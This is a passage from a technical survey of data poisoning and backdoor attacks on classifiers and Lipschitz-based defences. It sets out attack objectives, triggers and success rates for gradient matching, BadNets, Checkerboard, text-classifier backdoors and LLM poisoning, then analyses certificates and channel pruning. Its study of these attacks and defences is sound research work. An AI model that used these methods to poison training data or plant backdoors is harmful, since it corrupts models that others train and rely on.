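Geiping and colleagues wanted an attack that would survive training from scratch. If an attacker could insert the target image x_t with the wrong label y_adv, the learner would simply memorise it. A clean-label attacker can't do this, but can alter correctly labelled images so that they push θ in the same direction. Let

g_t = ∇ℓ(θ; x_t, y_adv) and g_p = Σ ∇ℓ(θ; xᵢ + dᵢ, yᵢ)

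be the gradients with respect to θ for the mislabelled target and for the k poisons, where dᵢ is the change to image i. The attacker minimises

1 − cos(g_t, g_p)

while keeping every pixel of every dᵢ within δ. The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way. The attacker computes both at the parameters of one cleanly trained network, and doesn't need the rest of the training set.

A training step of size α along the overall training gradient g changes the loss on the mislabelled target by at most

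−α(g_t · g) + (M/2)α²‖g‖²

where M is the Lipschitz constant of g_t as θ changes. If g_t and g point in broadly the same direction, the first term is negative, and for a small enough step it outweighs the second. Ordinary training then teaches the network the attacker's label. The Lipschitz assumption here helps the attacker, because it ensures that the loss doesn't curve back upwards within a step. Geiping and colleagues prove a result of this kind, but it requires the gradients to stay aligned almost throughout training, and the attacker has aligned them at only one θ. In the runs they measured, the alignment stayed positive with the poison and was negative without it.

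On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the training images poisoned and δ = 16/255, the attack succeeded in 90% of trials against ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network. Feature collision succeeded in 1.25% in the same setting. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs, the attack succeeded in 80% of trials with 0.05% of the images poisoned and δ = 8/255. Computing that poison took less than four hours on a graphics processor, compared with an estimated 500 days for MetaPoison. These averages cover only ten targets each, with eight newly trained networks per target. The attacker also has to account for the crops and flips the learner applies to training images. When the learner used them but the attacker had ignored them, success on CIFAR-10 fell to 32.5%.

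### Triggers

Backdoors avoid the two-level problem altogether. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, copied some training images, stamped a trigger on each copy and gave it the label they wanted. If T(x) is the stamped version of x and y* the attacker's label, the learner minimises

Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) + Σ ℓ(θ; T(xⱼ), y*)

where the first sum covers the clean images and the second the stamped copies. The second sum is exactly what the attacker wants to be small, so the learner does the attacker's optimisation. The first sum keeps accuracy on clean inputs high.

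For handwritten digits, the trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, or a small pattern of bright pixels. The network gave the attacker's label to more than 99% of stamped test images, and its error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. The attack still worked when stamped copies made up 10% of the training set. Some filters in the network's first layer responded specifically to the trigger. Gu and colleagues then trained a detector of US traffic signs with a yellow square, a bomb or a flower as the trigger, each about the size of a Post-it note. It classified 90–94% of the stamped stop signs as speed-limit signs. They also photographed a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it, which the detector classified as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

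Gu and colleagues assumed that the attacker trains the model, and for some of the digit attacks they adjusted the step size or batch size. This gives the attacker more power than poisoning the data alone. Later work showed that poisoning the data is enough, and that the attack also works on models other than deep networks. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports success rates of 97–100% on two simple image sets, including for linear SVMs and random forests.

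### The common benchmark

By 2020 many attacks had high published success rates, but each rate had been measured in its own set-up. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, first recreated the original conditions of four attacks. Feature collision succeeded in 92% of trials, convex polytope in 88%, and two clean-label backdoors in 86% and 69%. The researchers then changed one condition at a time.

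Both collision attacks had been tested only on networks trained with the Adam optimiser and without crops or flips. With the more usual stochastic gradient descent, and with crops and flips, the success rate of feature collision fell to 51% and that of convex polytope to 19%. When the victim's target image was a mirror image of the attacker's, feature collision worked only 7% of the time. Some supposedly clean poisons were visibly distorted, including an unrecognisable cat, and limiting pixel changes to 8/255 weakened every attack. Even with the poisoned share fixed at 1%, success varied with the size of the training set, without a consistent trend, so the share k/n is not enough to compare two experiments.

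Schwarzschild and colleagues then proposed a standard test with random targets, 100 trials and a perturbation limit of 8/255. On CIFAR-10, feature collision succeeded in 22% of trials when the attacker knew the victim's frozen layers and in 7% when the attacker did not. When the victim trained from scratch on 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned, feature collision succeeded in 1.33% of trials and gradient matching did best, with 26%. Bullseye Polytope, a successor to convex polytope, reached 85% against known frozen layers but only 2.33% from scratch. The ranking changed on a set of small ImageNet pictures, where Bullseye Polytope beat gradient matching from scratch by 44% to 32%.

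Geiping and colleagues ran the same CIFAR-10 test themselves. Poison computed on a ResNet-18 worked on 45% of newly trained ResNet-18s but only 8% of VGG11 networks, which have a different design. When they computed the poison on a mixture of designs, it worked on 35% of VGG11 networks. A low score on the benchmark may therefore reflect the attacker's choice of network more than the victim's resistance.

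### Attacks on current classifiers

Average success rates also hide large differences between targets. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used gradient matching to try to get each of 100 CIFAR-10 airplane images misclassified as each of the nine other classes. The average success rate was 79%. The attack worked in all eight trials in 59% of the cases, and in fewer than 40% of the trials in 17% of the cases.

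Xu and colleagues could partly predict which images would resist poisoning. They trained 100 networks on clean data and recorded how often each network classified an image correctly during training. Gradient matching succeeded on 47% of the airplanes that were classified correctly most often, compared with 94% of those classified correctly least often. The gap depends on the poisoning budget. For dogs, a 1% budget flipped the classification of nearly all images, while a 0.1% budget flipped 26% of those most often classified correctly and 66% of those least often classified correctly. The measure didn't work reliably on a harder dataset with 200 classes.

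The finished model's confidence in an image did not predict how easily the image could be poisoned. In one comparison, steady airplane images had an average final confidence of 0.9985, and the model misclassified them as birds in 47% of attacks. A less steady group had a higher confidence, 0.9999, but the model misclassified those images as birds in 90% of attacks. Confidence rises with the margin, so an image can have a large margin in the clean model and still be easy to poison.

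Clean-label backdoors have improved more dramatically. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, derived a trigger without any data or trained network. They looked for the pattern g, with values between −1 and 1, that stands out most from the natural variation of images. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be alike, and under a simple model of this tendency the best pattern maximises

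Σ (gᵢ − gⱼ)²

over all pairs of neighbouring pixels. (A second term only rewards values far from zero.) Each pair contributes most when one value is +1 and the other −1, which gives a checkerboard.

Yang and colleagues added this pattern at a strength of 10/255 to 20 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, all from the class they wanted the model to predict. A ResNet-18 trained on the result then assigned 96% of stamped test images to that class. With one poisoned image, it assigned 74%. The best earlier attack they ran at the same budget and pixel limit reached 10%, though most of those attacks were designed for larger budgets. A small vision transformer trained from scratch was harder to poison. Twenty poisoned images gave a success rate of 36%, and 100 gave 54%, which rose to 95% when the attacker doubled the strength of the trigger at test time.

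They also fine-tuned three larger ImageNet-pretrained networks on 100 ImageNet classes. The attack succeeded 79–85% of the time at a strength of 16/255, with 0.4% of the training set poisoned. The poisoned images made up 40% of the target class, so an attacker would need access to a large part of that class.

When the CIFAR-10 network was trained on clean data, the same checkerboard made it assign at most 5% of images to the target class. The 20 poisoned examples made the model highly sensitive in a direction to which the clean model barely responded. A certificate covering every change of 10/255 to the test image would rule out this trigger only if it held for the poisoned model.

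A text trigger may be a word, a sentence or, as in *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025), a style of writing. Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, note that attacks with correct labels are harder than attacks with false ones. A model can learn to label an enthusiastic film review "positive" from its wording, so it relies little on the trigger. They therefore put triggers into reviews that a clean model gets wrong or is unsure about, which strengthened attacks on BERT, RoBERTa and other text classifiers. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports improvements to most of ten text attacks with correct labels and as little as 1% poison. However, its method adds a term to the training loss, so the attacker must control training, as in *BadNets*.

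Models that learn from images and captions together are also vulnerable. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) altered captions in the training data of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, and reached success rates of up to 96% for targeted attacks and 99% for backdoors. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in a large language model.

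Much of this evidence still comes from small data sets and older networks, as does much of the evidence on defences. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers test backdoor defences, found that over 73% of defences were evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10 and that few tests included clean-label attacks. In its own experiments, results on these data sets did not carry over to more realistic ones.

### How large the changes are

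*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) uses limits on the change to each label and on the change to the test input, in addition to k and δ. The attacks are sorted below by these four measures.

| Attack | Poisoned examples | Change to each training input | Label | Change to test input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision, frozen layers | 1 in 1,801 | 2/255 per pixel | kept | none |
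| Feature collision, all layers retrained | about 50 | 30% blend of the target, plus optimisation | kept | none |
| Gradient matching on ImageNet | 0.05% | 8/255 per pixel | kept | none |
| *BadNets* on digits | 10% | one or a few pixels, from dark to bright | changed | same trigger |
| *Checkerboard* on CIFAR-10 | 20 in 50,000 | 10/255 per pixel | kept | 10/255 per pixel |
| Label flips on vehicle sounds | 48 (0.5%) | none | changed | none |

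The last row comes from *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), in which relabelling 48 training examples made a classifier mistake 96% of trucks for cars. Overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up only about 3% of the data, so misclassifying all of them could lower accuracy by at most about three percentage points. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) gives an example in which relabelling two digits is enough to change a chosen prediction.

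A Lipschitz bound on the loss as x changes doesn't cover attacks that flip only labels, because x stays the same. The hinge loss of an example with a score of 3 is 0 when its label is +1 and 4 when its label is −1. A proof has to limit the number of flipped labels separately, or include labels in its measure of distance.

Whether a visible trigger counts as a large change depends on how distance is measured. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the attacker turns one black pixel of a 28 × 28 digit white, the largest change to any pixel is 1, about 32 times the limit of 8/255. In straight-line distance, the image has moved by 1, but changing all 784 pixels by 8/255 would move it by 0.88. A conspicuous dot and an invisible change to every pixel may therefore count as almost the same size under a guarantee stated in straight-line distance.

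The attacks with small δ are the hardest cases for a Lipschitz argument about the whole training set. The ImageNet attack changed 0.05% of the images, by at most 8/255 per pixel. The largest pixel change in each image, averaged over all the images, is therefore at most 0.000016 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the checkerboard attack on CIFAR-10 gives the same figure. Changes this small reversed confident predictions. If distance is measured as the average change to the training data, these learners have a very large training sensitivity, and limiting δ to a few brightness steps does not make them safe.

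## Lipschitz continuity in the input: what a margin certificate proves

A backdoor attack changes the test input as well as the training set, so a model whose output changes little when its input is perturbed should be harder to trigger. For a fixed θ, the input sensitivity L limits how much the output can change for a perturbation of a given size. One can use L to prove that no perturbation smaller than some radius will flip the prediction. Researchers developed these proofs to defend against evasion attacks. A small L rules out backdoors whose triggers are smaller than the radius, but it does not make a model hard to poison. Distances below are Euclidean, with pixel brightness running from 0 to 1, unless stated otherwise.

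### From margin to radius

In a two-class model such as the toy spam filter, the prediction can't flip unless the input moves by at least the absolute value of the score divided by L.

With more classes the model returns a list of scores, and L limits how far the whole list can move. If the input moves by r, the list moves by at most Lr. The prediction flips when a rival score overtakes the leading one. Let the leading score fall by a and the rival rise by b. The attacker wants a + b to be as large as possible, but a² + b² can't exceed (Lr)². The best choice is to split the movement equally, with a = b = Lr/√2, which closes the gap by √2 × Lr. The prediction therefore cannot flip as long as

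r < margin / (L√2)

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) proved that, for any number of classes, a classifier's prediction cannot change until the input has moved by at least the margin divided by √2·L, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the score vector. If the top two scores are 0.9 and 0.2, the margin is 0.7. With L = 1, the input must move at least 0.7/√2, or about 0.49, before the two scores can meet at 0.55. With L = 10, that distance is about 0.05.

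The factor of √2 is specific to straight-line distance. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on these methods, gives the general formula. If distance means the largest change to any coordinate, the factor is 2, because both scores can move by the full Lr. If it means the sum of the changes, the factor is 1.

Once L is known, computing the certificate takes one evaluation of the model. The certificate covers every change to the input within the radius, including changes nobody has thought to try. It may understate the model's robustness, since the nearest input with a different prediction can lie well outside the radius.

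The certified radius depends only on the ratio of the margin to L. Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies both the margin and L by 10, so the radius doesn't change. A large margin alone is therefore not evidence of robustness. Brau and colleagues show this for one CIFAR-10 photograph. An ordinary 56-layer network classified it with a margin of 10.2, but changing the image by about 0.07 reduced that margin to zero. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

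### Bounding L for a network

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that imperceptible changes to the pixels could make every network they studied misclassify images. They called the altered images adversarial examples. To understand how such small changes could have such large effects, they calculated how much each layer can amplify a change.

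A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, adds a constant, and sets negative results to zero (ReLU). Neither of the last two steps can increase the distance between two inputs. The layer's Lipschitz constant is therefore at most the norm of W, the largest factor by which W stretches any vector. If one layer at most doubles a change and the next at most triples it, the two together make it at most six times as large. Multiplying the norms of all the layers' matrices gives an upper bound on L.

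For AlexNet, an influential image network, the bounds for the eight layers ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000. With that value for L, a margin of 0.7 would give a radius of 0.0000006, far less than one step of brightness in a single pixel.

The product of the layers' norms can greatly overstate L because the layers may stretch different directions. Suppose the first layer multiplies one coordinate by 10 and the other by 0.1, and the second layer does the reverse. Each layer has a norm of 10, so the bound is 100, but together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Szegedy and colleagues noted that a small enough bound rules out adversarial examples, but a large one doesn't prove that they exist. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes that computing a network's exact constant is NP-hard.

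Tsuzuku and colleagues measured how loose the certificate was for a small image network. Their bound on L was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find. The median certified radius was 0.012, while an evasion attack needed a median change of 0.97, so the certificate guaranteed only about a hundredth of the network's apparent robustness.

They then changed the training to make the certificates useful. The user picks a desired radius c. Before computing the loss, the learner adds √2 × cL to the score of every wrong class, so an example has a low loss only if the correct class leads by more than that amount. The learner can achieve this by widening the margin or by lowering L. In the same small network, the bound on L fell to 1.42 times the steepest slope found, and the median certified radius rose to 1.02, which is larger than the perturbation the attack had needed against the ordinary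 network.

This training method reduces accuracy. On photographs of house numbers, a 16-layer network trained with it classified 96.4% of test images correctly, compared with 98.3% for an ordinary one, and its median radius was only about 0.03. Changing the layers and increasing c raised the median above 0.08, but accuracy dropped to 86%. If c is extremely large, the learner can do no better than return the same scores for every input, which makes the classifier perfectly robust but useless.

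### Networks built with L = 1

Later designs fix the Lipschitz constant in advance by using orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input and so preserve the distance between any two points. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove in their systematic review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, that such a matrix has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. A stack of them also has a constant of 1, matching the product bound exactly, because no layer stretches or shrinks distances.

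Ordinary training would soon make the matrices non-orthogonal. One remedy is a penalty that grows as WᵀW departs from the identity matrix, but this only keeps W close to orthogonal. Another is to let the learner adjust an unrestricted matrix A and use W = exp(A − Aᵀ), which is orthogonal for any A. The learner can also start from an orthogonal W and make only updates that keep it orthogonal.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) trains networks of up to two billion parameters with restricted updates, multiplying the weight matrix W by a small rotation at each step. Computing the rotation exactly is slow, so the method uses the first few terms of a series, which is accurate for small steps. After each pass through the training data, it replaces W with the nearest orthogonal matrix to remove the accumulated error.

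LipNeXt also had to do without convolutions, the sliding filters that most image networks use. The paper proves that a filter sliding over a single channel and wrapping around at the edges preserves distances only if it has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter can only shift the picture and possibly flip the sign of its values. LipNeXt therefore shifts some of its features sideways, up or down, and does its learning in the orthogonal matrices between the shifts.

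Standard attention, the layer transformers use to combine information from different parts of the input, has no finite Lipschitz constant. It multiplies the input by itself, so its slope grows without limit, like that of x². Some modified versions have finite constants, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

A network with L = 1 can still give every image a tiny margin, in which case its certified radii are correct but too small to be of much use. Designers therefore combine the orthogonal layers with losses that reward wide margins. Many of these losses are based on adding an offset to the wrong classes. LipNeXt's loss, for example, adjusts the offset according to which rival class is closest.

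### How large the certified radii are

The table gives the clean and certified accuracy, in percent, that Hu and colleagues report. The radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 are about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. For comparison, the first row shows an orthogonal network that Trockman and Kolter published in 2021.

| Data and network | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2021 network | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
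| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10, larger LipNeXt with generated images | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100, larger LipNeXt with generated images | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, LipNeXt | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |

The generated images come from a diffusion model and enlarge the training set. Without them, making LipNeXt bigger raised its clean accuracy but lowered its certified accuracy. Accuracy at small radii also trades off against accuracy at large radii. One older network certifies 49.0% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 108/255, more than LipNeXt does without generated images, but its clean accuracy is only 71.6%.

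On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate models for two radii. The first has a clean accuracy of 57.0% and a certified accuracy of 41.2% at a radius of 36/255. The second, trained for a radius of 1, has a clean accuracy of 41.0% and a certified accuracy of 22.4% at that radius. The best earlier Lipschitz network in their comparison certified 14.2% at a radius of 1. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), the leading methods for Euclidean changes are Lipschitz networks and randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote.

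### A 1-Lipschitz model that poison can move

All these results describe a model after training. A little poison in the training data can still move a 1-Lipschitz model far, as the toy spam filter showed. A second one-dimensional example shows what happens to the certificates.

The learner receives 100 points labelled − with mean −1 and 100 points labelled + with mean +1. As in the toy filter, it places a threshold t midway between the class means and gives a point x the score x − t. On the clean data t = 0, so a test point at 0.4 has a score of 0.4, and the model labels it + with a certified radius of 0.4.

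An attacker now adds ten points at x = 20, all labelled +. The mean of the + class rises to (100 × 1 + 10 × 20)/110, or about 2.73, and t moves to (2.73 − 1)/2, or about 0.86. The test point's score falls to 0.4 − 0.86 = −0.46, so the model labels it −.

L = 1 before and after the attack, and both certificates are correct. The first proves that no change to the test point smaller than 0.4 can flip the clean model's prediction, but the attacker didn't change the test point. The second proves that the poisoned model predicts the wrong label within a radius of 0.46, which is larger than the clean model's radius for the right label.

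A certificate proves that a prediction is stable, but the prediction can still be wrong. Certified accuracy accounts for correctness because it counts only test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Like ordinary accuracy, though, it may not reveal a targeted attack on a single image.

Poison placed further out would move t further, and L doesn't limit how far. More generally, if a score function f is 1-Lipschitz, then so is −f, which reverses every label, so a learner restricted to L = 1 can still produce either of two models that disagree everywhere.

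If a poisoned model classifies a clean training image correctly with a certified radius of 0.4, it gives the same label to every test image within 0.4 of that image. An attacker therefore can't change the label of a test image that close without first reducing the training image's margin. This protects few targets, because different photographs are usually much further apart. Two CIFAR-10 images that differ by 5% of the brightness range in each of their 3,072 colour values are 2.8 apart.

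Feature collision and gradient matching change the training data, not the target image, so the image's margin certificate doesn't protect against them. Limiting their damage requires a bound on how much the trained model can change when its training data changes.

### Triggers smaller than the radius

A margin certificate can protect against a backdoor because the backdoor's trigger changes the test input. If a trigger moves an image by a distance of 0.3 and the trained model has a certified radius of 0.4 on the clean image, the trigger can't flip the prediction. The proof uses only the trained model's margin and Lipschitz constant L, so it holds regardless of how many training examples the attacker poisoned or how they were labeled.

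The defender doesn't need the clean image, because the certificate can be computed at the stamped image that the deployed model receives. If the certified radius around the stamped image is larger than the change the trigger made, the clean image must lie within that radius and have the same prediction. That prediction may still be wrong, since poison could have changed how the model classifies the clean image, but the trigger didn't cause the error.

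For a backdoor to work, the model must have small radii on the image both with and without the trigger. If the model gives the two versions different labels, their radii can't add up to more than the size of the trigger, because otherwise some point between them would need to have both labels.

*BadNets* used a single bright pixel as a trigger, which moves a greyscale digit a distance of at most 1. The small network that Tsuzuku and colleagues trained for wide margins on clean data had a median certified radius of 1.02, so on more than half of the test images, no single-pixel change could flip its prediction. Poisoned training data could give a similar network smaller margins, but a working backdoor would then show up as a drop in certified accuracy on clean test images, even if ordinary accuracy stayed high.

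The defender has to use the poisoned model's Lipschitz constant L, since poison can make a network more sensitive, as in the *Checkerboard* attack. Poisoned data can't raise L above 1 in a network that is 1-Lipschitz by construction. If the attacker supplies the finished weights, as in *BadNets*, the defender must check that the weight matrices are orthogonal.

Mistakes in this computation can invalidate the guarantee. A common method for finding a matrix's norm approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes L too small and the radius too large. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in the reference program for one kind of certified network. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of the MNIST test set at a radius of 1.58, even though adversarial examples existed within that distance. Brau and colleagues also point out that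 LipNeXt uses low-precision arithmetic to save computing resources, so whether its constant is valid depends on rounding during training.

### Why visible patches escape

Most published triggers are much larger than the radii in the table. Turning one pixel of a colour image from black to white moves the image by √3, or about 1.7, since all three colour values change by 1. A 3 × 3 patch can move it by √27, or about 5.2. A model with L = 1 would need a margin of about 7.3 to certify a prediction against every such patch.

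Even the checkerboard pattern, which changes each colour value by 10/255, moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 2.2, about five times the largest CIFAR-10 radius in the table.

Better training can't extend the radii indefinitely. If a model correctly classifies two images with different labels, their certified radii can't both exceed half the distance between the images. A guarantee based on the number of altered pixels would suit small patches better than one based on Euclidean distance.

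In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved that an attacker who has never seen the training data can plant a backdoor with one poisoned example if the trigger is large enough. Their simplest case is a linear classifier with score w·x, trained with the hinge loss and the same constant C as the support vector machine described earlier. The attacker adds one example p, labelled +1, in a direction in which the clean data have no component.

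While the score of p is below 1, the hinge loss moves w in the direction of p. The penalty on large weights opposes this, but if p is longer than 1/√C, the loss outweighs the penalty until p reaches a score of 1. If C = 1, a poison only slightly longer than 1 is enough. Clean inputs have no component in the direction of p, so their scores don't change.

Suppose those clean scores all lie between −3 and 3. At test time the attacker adds 3p to an input, which raises its score by 3 and makes it at least zero, so the classifier assigns it to the + class. This doesn't contradict the certificate, because an input with a score of −3 has a radius of 3/L, and any trigger that changes its class must be at least that long.

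Real clean data usually have some component in every direction, so Peinemann and colleagues draw the direction at random and make the poison long enough to outweigh the clean examples' contribution along it. In tests on image, text and tabular data, poisons much shorter than the proof requires made the model assign every triggered input to the attacker's class. For networks with ReLU layers, the attacker must also know a local Lipschitz bound at the poison, and the trigger strength that the proof requires grows with that bound. The paper doesn't consider whether a defender would notice the poison as an outlier.

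### Removing the most sensitive channels

A defender can also use Lipschitz constants to look for a backdoor instead of certifying its absence. In *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022) assume that some part of a backdoored network must react strongly to the trigger. They look for it among the channels, the outputs of the individual filters in each convolutional layer.

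The Lipschitz constant of the map from the input image to a channel is at most the norm of that channel's weights multiplied by the norms of all the earlier layers. Channels in the same layer share the earlier layers, so the defender can rank them by the norms of their own weights. Zheng and colleagues compute the mean and standard deviation of these norms in each layer, and zero the weights of any channel whose norm is more than u standard deviations above the mean. They used u = 3 for CIFAR-10 and u = 5 for Tiny-ImageNet.

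The method needs no data or retraining, and took under three seconds on an ordinary processor. Zheng and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 networks with seven kinds of backdoor, including clean-label attacks and triggers that differ from image to image. Pruning reduced the average attack success rate from 98.72% to 2.81%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.03% to 93.36%. Briefly retraining the same networks on 500 clean images left an average success rate of 36%. On Tiny-ImageNet, pruning reduced the success rate from 97.47% to 1.89%.

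Some triggers in these tests were 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 patches, which are far too large for current certificates. Pruning can handle them because it identifies channels that are unusually sensitive compared with their neighbours, which requires no proof about the trigger's size.

Zheng and colleagues plotted each channel's Lipschitz bound against how much the trigger changed that channel's output, and found a strong correlation. But a backdoor need not produce channels with unusually large bounds, so the method gives no guarantee. It also estimates the norms used in the bounds with a shortcut that can understate them, which is acceptable for ranking channels but not for a certificate.

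*Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), a survey of backdoor removal methods, points out that the channels in Zheng and colleagues' own plots don't fall into two separate groups. Most react to the trigger to some extent, so any cut-off is a compromise. *MARS* (2025) similarly objects that pruning too much reduces clean accuracy and pruning too little leaves the backdoor working. The best cut-off also varies with the network. It was about u = 9 for VGG-16, while values between 3 and 4 generally worked for the other designs.

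An attacker who knows about the defence can try to avoid leaving outliers, for instance by spreading the response to the trigger over many channels. The attacker can also keep the backdoor inactive until after the check. *Silent Until Sparse* (2025) describes a backdoor that becomes active when the user removes some of the released model's weights to make it run faster. Pruning the released model by channel sensitivity did not prevent this.

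## When every training example is changed a little: from low poisoned loss to low clean loss

The reasoning behind a margin certificate, which compares a model's behavior on two inputs, can be adapted to compare its loss on two training sets, the clean set and the attacker's altered version. If the two sets are close and the model's loss changes little between nearby examples, a model with low loss on the altered set must also have low loss on the clean one. In this section, L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss, not of the score.

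This argument avoids the main difficulty with poisoning, that an attacker may push the learner to a very different θ. For any θ the learner returns, the defender can measure the loss on the altered data and calculate a bound on L. These two numbers, together with a limit on how far the attacker moved the data, bound the loss on the clean data, which the defender never sees.

### Pairing clean and altered examples

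Pair each clean example with its altered copy. If the two are a distance d apart, their losses under θ differ by at most Ld. Averaging over the pairs, the two sets' losses differ by at most L times the average distance. The pairing with the smallest average distance gives the tightest bound. That smallest average is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance one has to move the data to turn one set into the other. If it is at most ρ, then

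clean loss ≤ poisoned loss + Lρ

Suppose L = 2 and the model's average loss on the altered set is 0.05. If the attacker moved every example by 0.1, ρ is 0.1 and the clean loss is at most 0.05 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.25. If the attacker moved 3% of the examples by 10 and left the rest alone, ρ is 0.3 and the bound is 0.65. The hinge loss of a misclassified example is at least 1, so the error rate on the clean training set is at most 25% in the first case and 65% in the second, and the second limit is higher than the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

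The argument therefore works best against an attacker who changes every example (k = n) by a small δ. It also covers only the average loss, and a low average loss on clean data protects against availability attacks but not targeted ones. Gradient matching on ImageNet, for example, moved the training images so little on average that Lρ would be tiny for any moderate L. It still succeeded because it targeted a single test image, whose loss barely affects the average.

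### Altering the whole training set

A social media company might alter all the photos it publishes so that nobody else can train a useful model on them. The labels stay correct, and the changes are usually too small to notice. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) lists several names for this kind of poisoning, including unlearnable examples, availability attacks and delusive attacks.

In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) made such poison with an evasion attack. They trained a network on clean data, changed each training image by up to 8/255 per pixel to raise that network's loss, and kept the original labels. A new ResNet-18 trained on the altered CIFAR-10 images classified 6.25% of clean test images correctly, compared with 94.56% after clean training and 10% for guessing. On ImageNet, a version of the attack that pushed each class towards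 another chosen class reduced accuracy from 66.6% to 3.6% with changes of only 4/255.

The networks couldn't even classify the clean originals of their own training images. We can use the transfer argument to calculate how sensitive such a network must be. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for networks, is at least 0.69 for any misclassified example. If a network has almost no loss on the altered images but misclassifies nine in ten of the originals, the average losses differ by at least about 0.62. The images moved by at most 8/255, or 0.031, so L must be at least 20 when distance is measured by the largest pixel change.

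Independent random noise of the same size did little damage, leaving accuracy at 90.5%. The harmful changes carry information about the wrong class. When Fowl and colleagues relabelled each altered image with the class the first network predicted for it, new networks trained on the relabelled images did almost as well as networks trained on clean data.

*Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) explains the effect with a two-class model. One strong feature averages +1 in the first class and −1 in the second, and many weak features average +η and −η. Suppose η = 0.01, there are 30,000 weak features, and every feature has noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best classifier adds the strong feature to 0.01 times the sum of the weak ones, and is right 97.7% of the time.

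The attacker shifts each weak feature by 0.02 towards the opposite class, which reverses its average. The best classifier for the altered data now gives the weak features negative weights. It is right 97.7% of the time on altered data but only 15.9% of the time on clean data. An average example of the first class scores 4 when altered. Undoing the 30,000 shifts of 0.02, each with a weight of −0.01, lowers the score by 6 to −2, so the clean example is misclassified. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 84.1% of the time on both altered and clean data. If distance means the largest change to any feature, the score has a Lipschitz constant of 301 for the classifier that uses the weak features and 1 for the classifier that uses only the strong feature.

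Experiments with shallow networks partly support this explanation. In *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), Fowl and colleagues' poison reduced a two-layer network's accuracy only from 56.2% to 55.8%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that small pixel changes can't move a shallow network's features far, while deep layers amplify those changes. But their own attack, MI-UE, which makes the features of altered images in the same class nearly alike, reduced the same network's accuracy to 17.8%.

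These attacks depend on altering nearly every training example. When Fowl and colleagues altered only part of the training set, networks did about as well as those trained on the unaltered part alone. An artist who alters a few pictures this way keeps them from being useful for training, but has little effect on what the model learns from the rest of the data.

### The Lipschitz constant as a regulariser

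Farokhi (2020), in *Regularization Helps with Mitigating Poisoning Attacks*, turned the transfer argument into a training method. Clean records come from a distribution P and malicious ones from Q, and a share β of the training data is malicious. Moving that share from Q back to P costs at most β times the Wasserstein distance W(Q, P). The n training records are a random sample from the mixture, which adds a sampling error ζ. With high probability, P therefore lies within

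ρ = ζ + βW(Q, P)

of the training data. The defender doesn't know which distribution within this distance is P, so the learner looks for the θ whose loss is lowest on the worst of them. This is called distributionally robust optimisation, and the set of candidate distributions is called a Wasserstein ball.

Finding the worst distribution exactly can be difficult. Farokhi replaces its loss with the upper bound from the transfer argument, so the learner minimises

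(1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) + ρL(θ)

where L(θ) is the Lipschitz constant of the loss at θ. The second term does the job of the usual penalty on large parameters. The minimum value is also an upper bound on the expected loss on clean data, as long as P really is in the ball.

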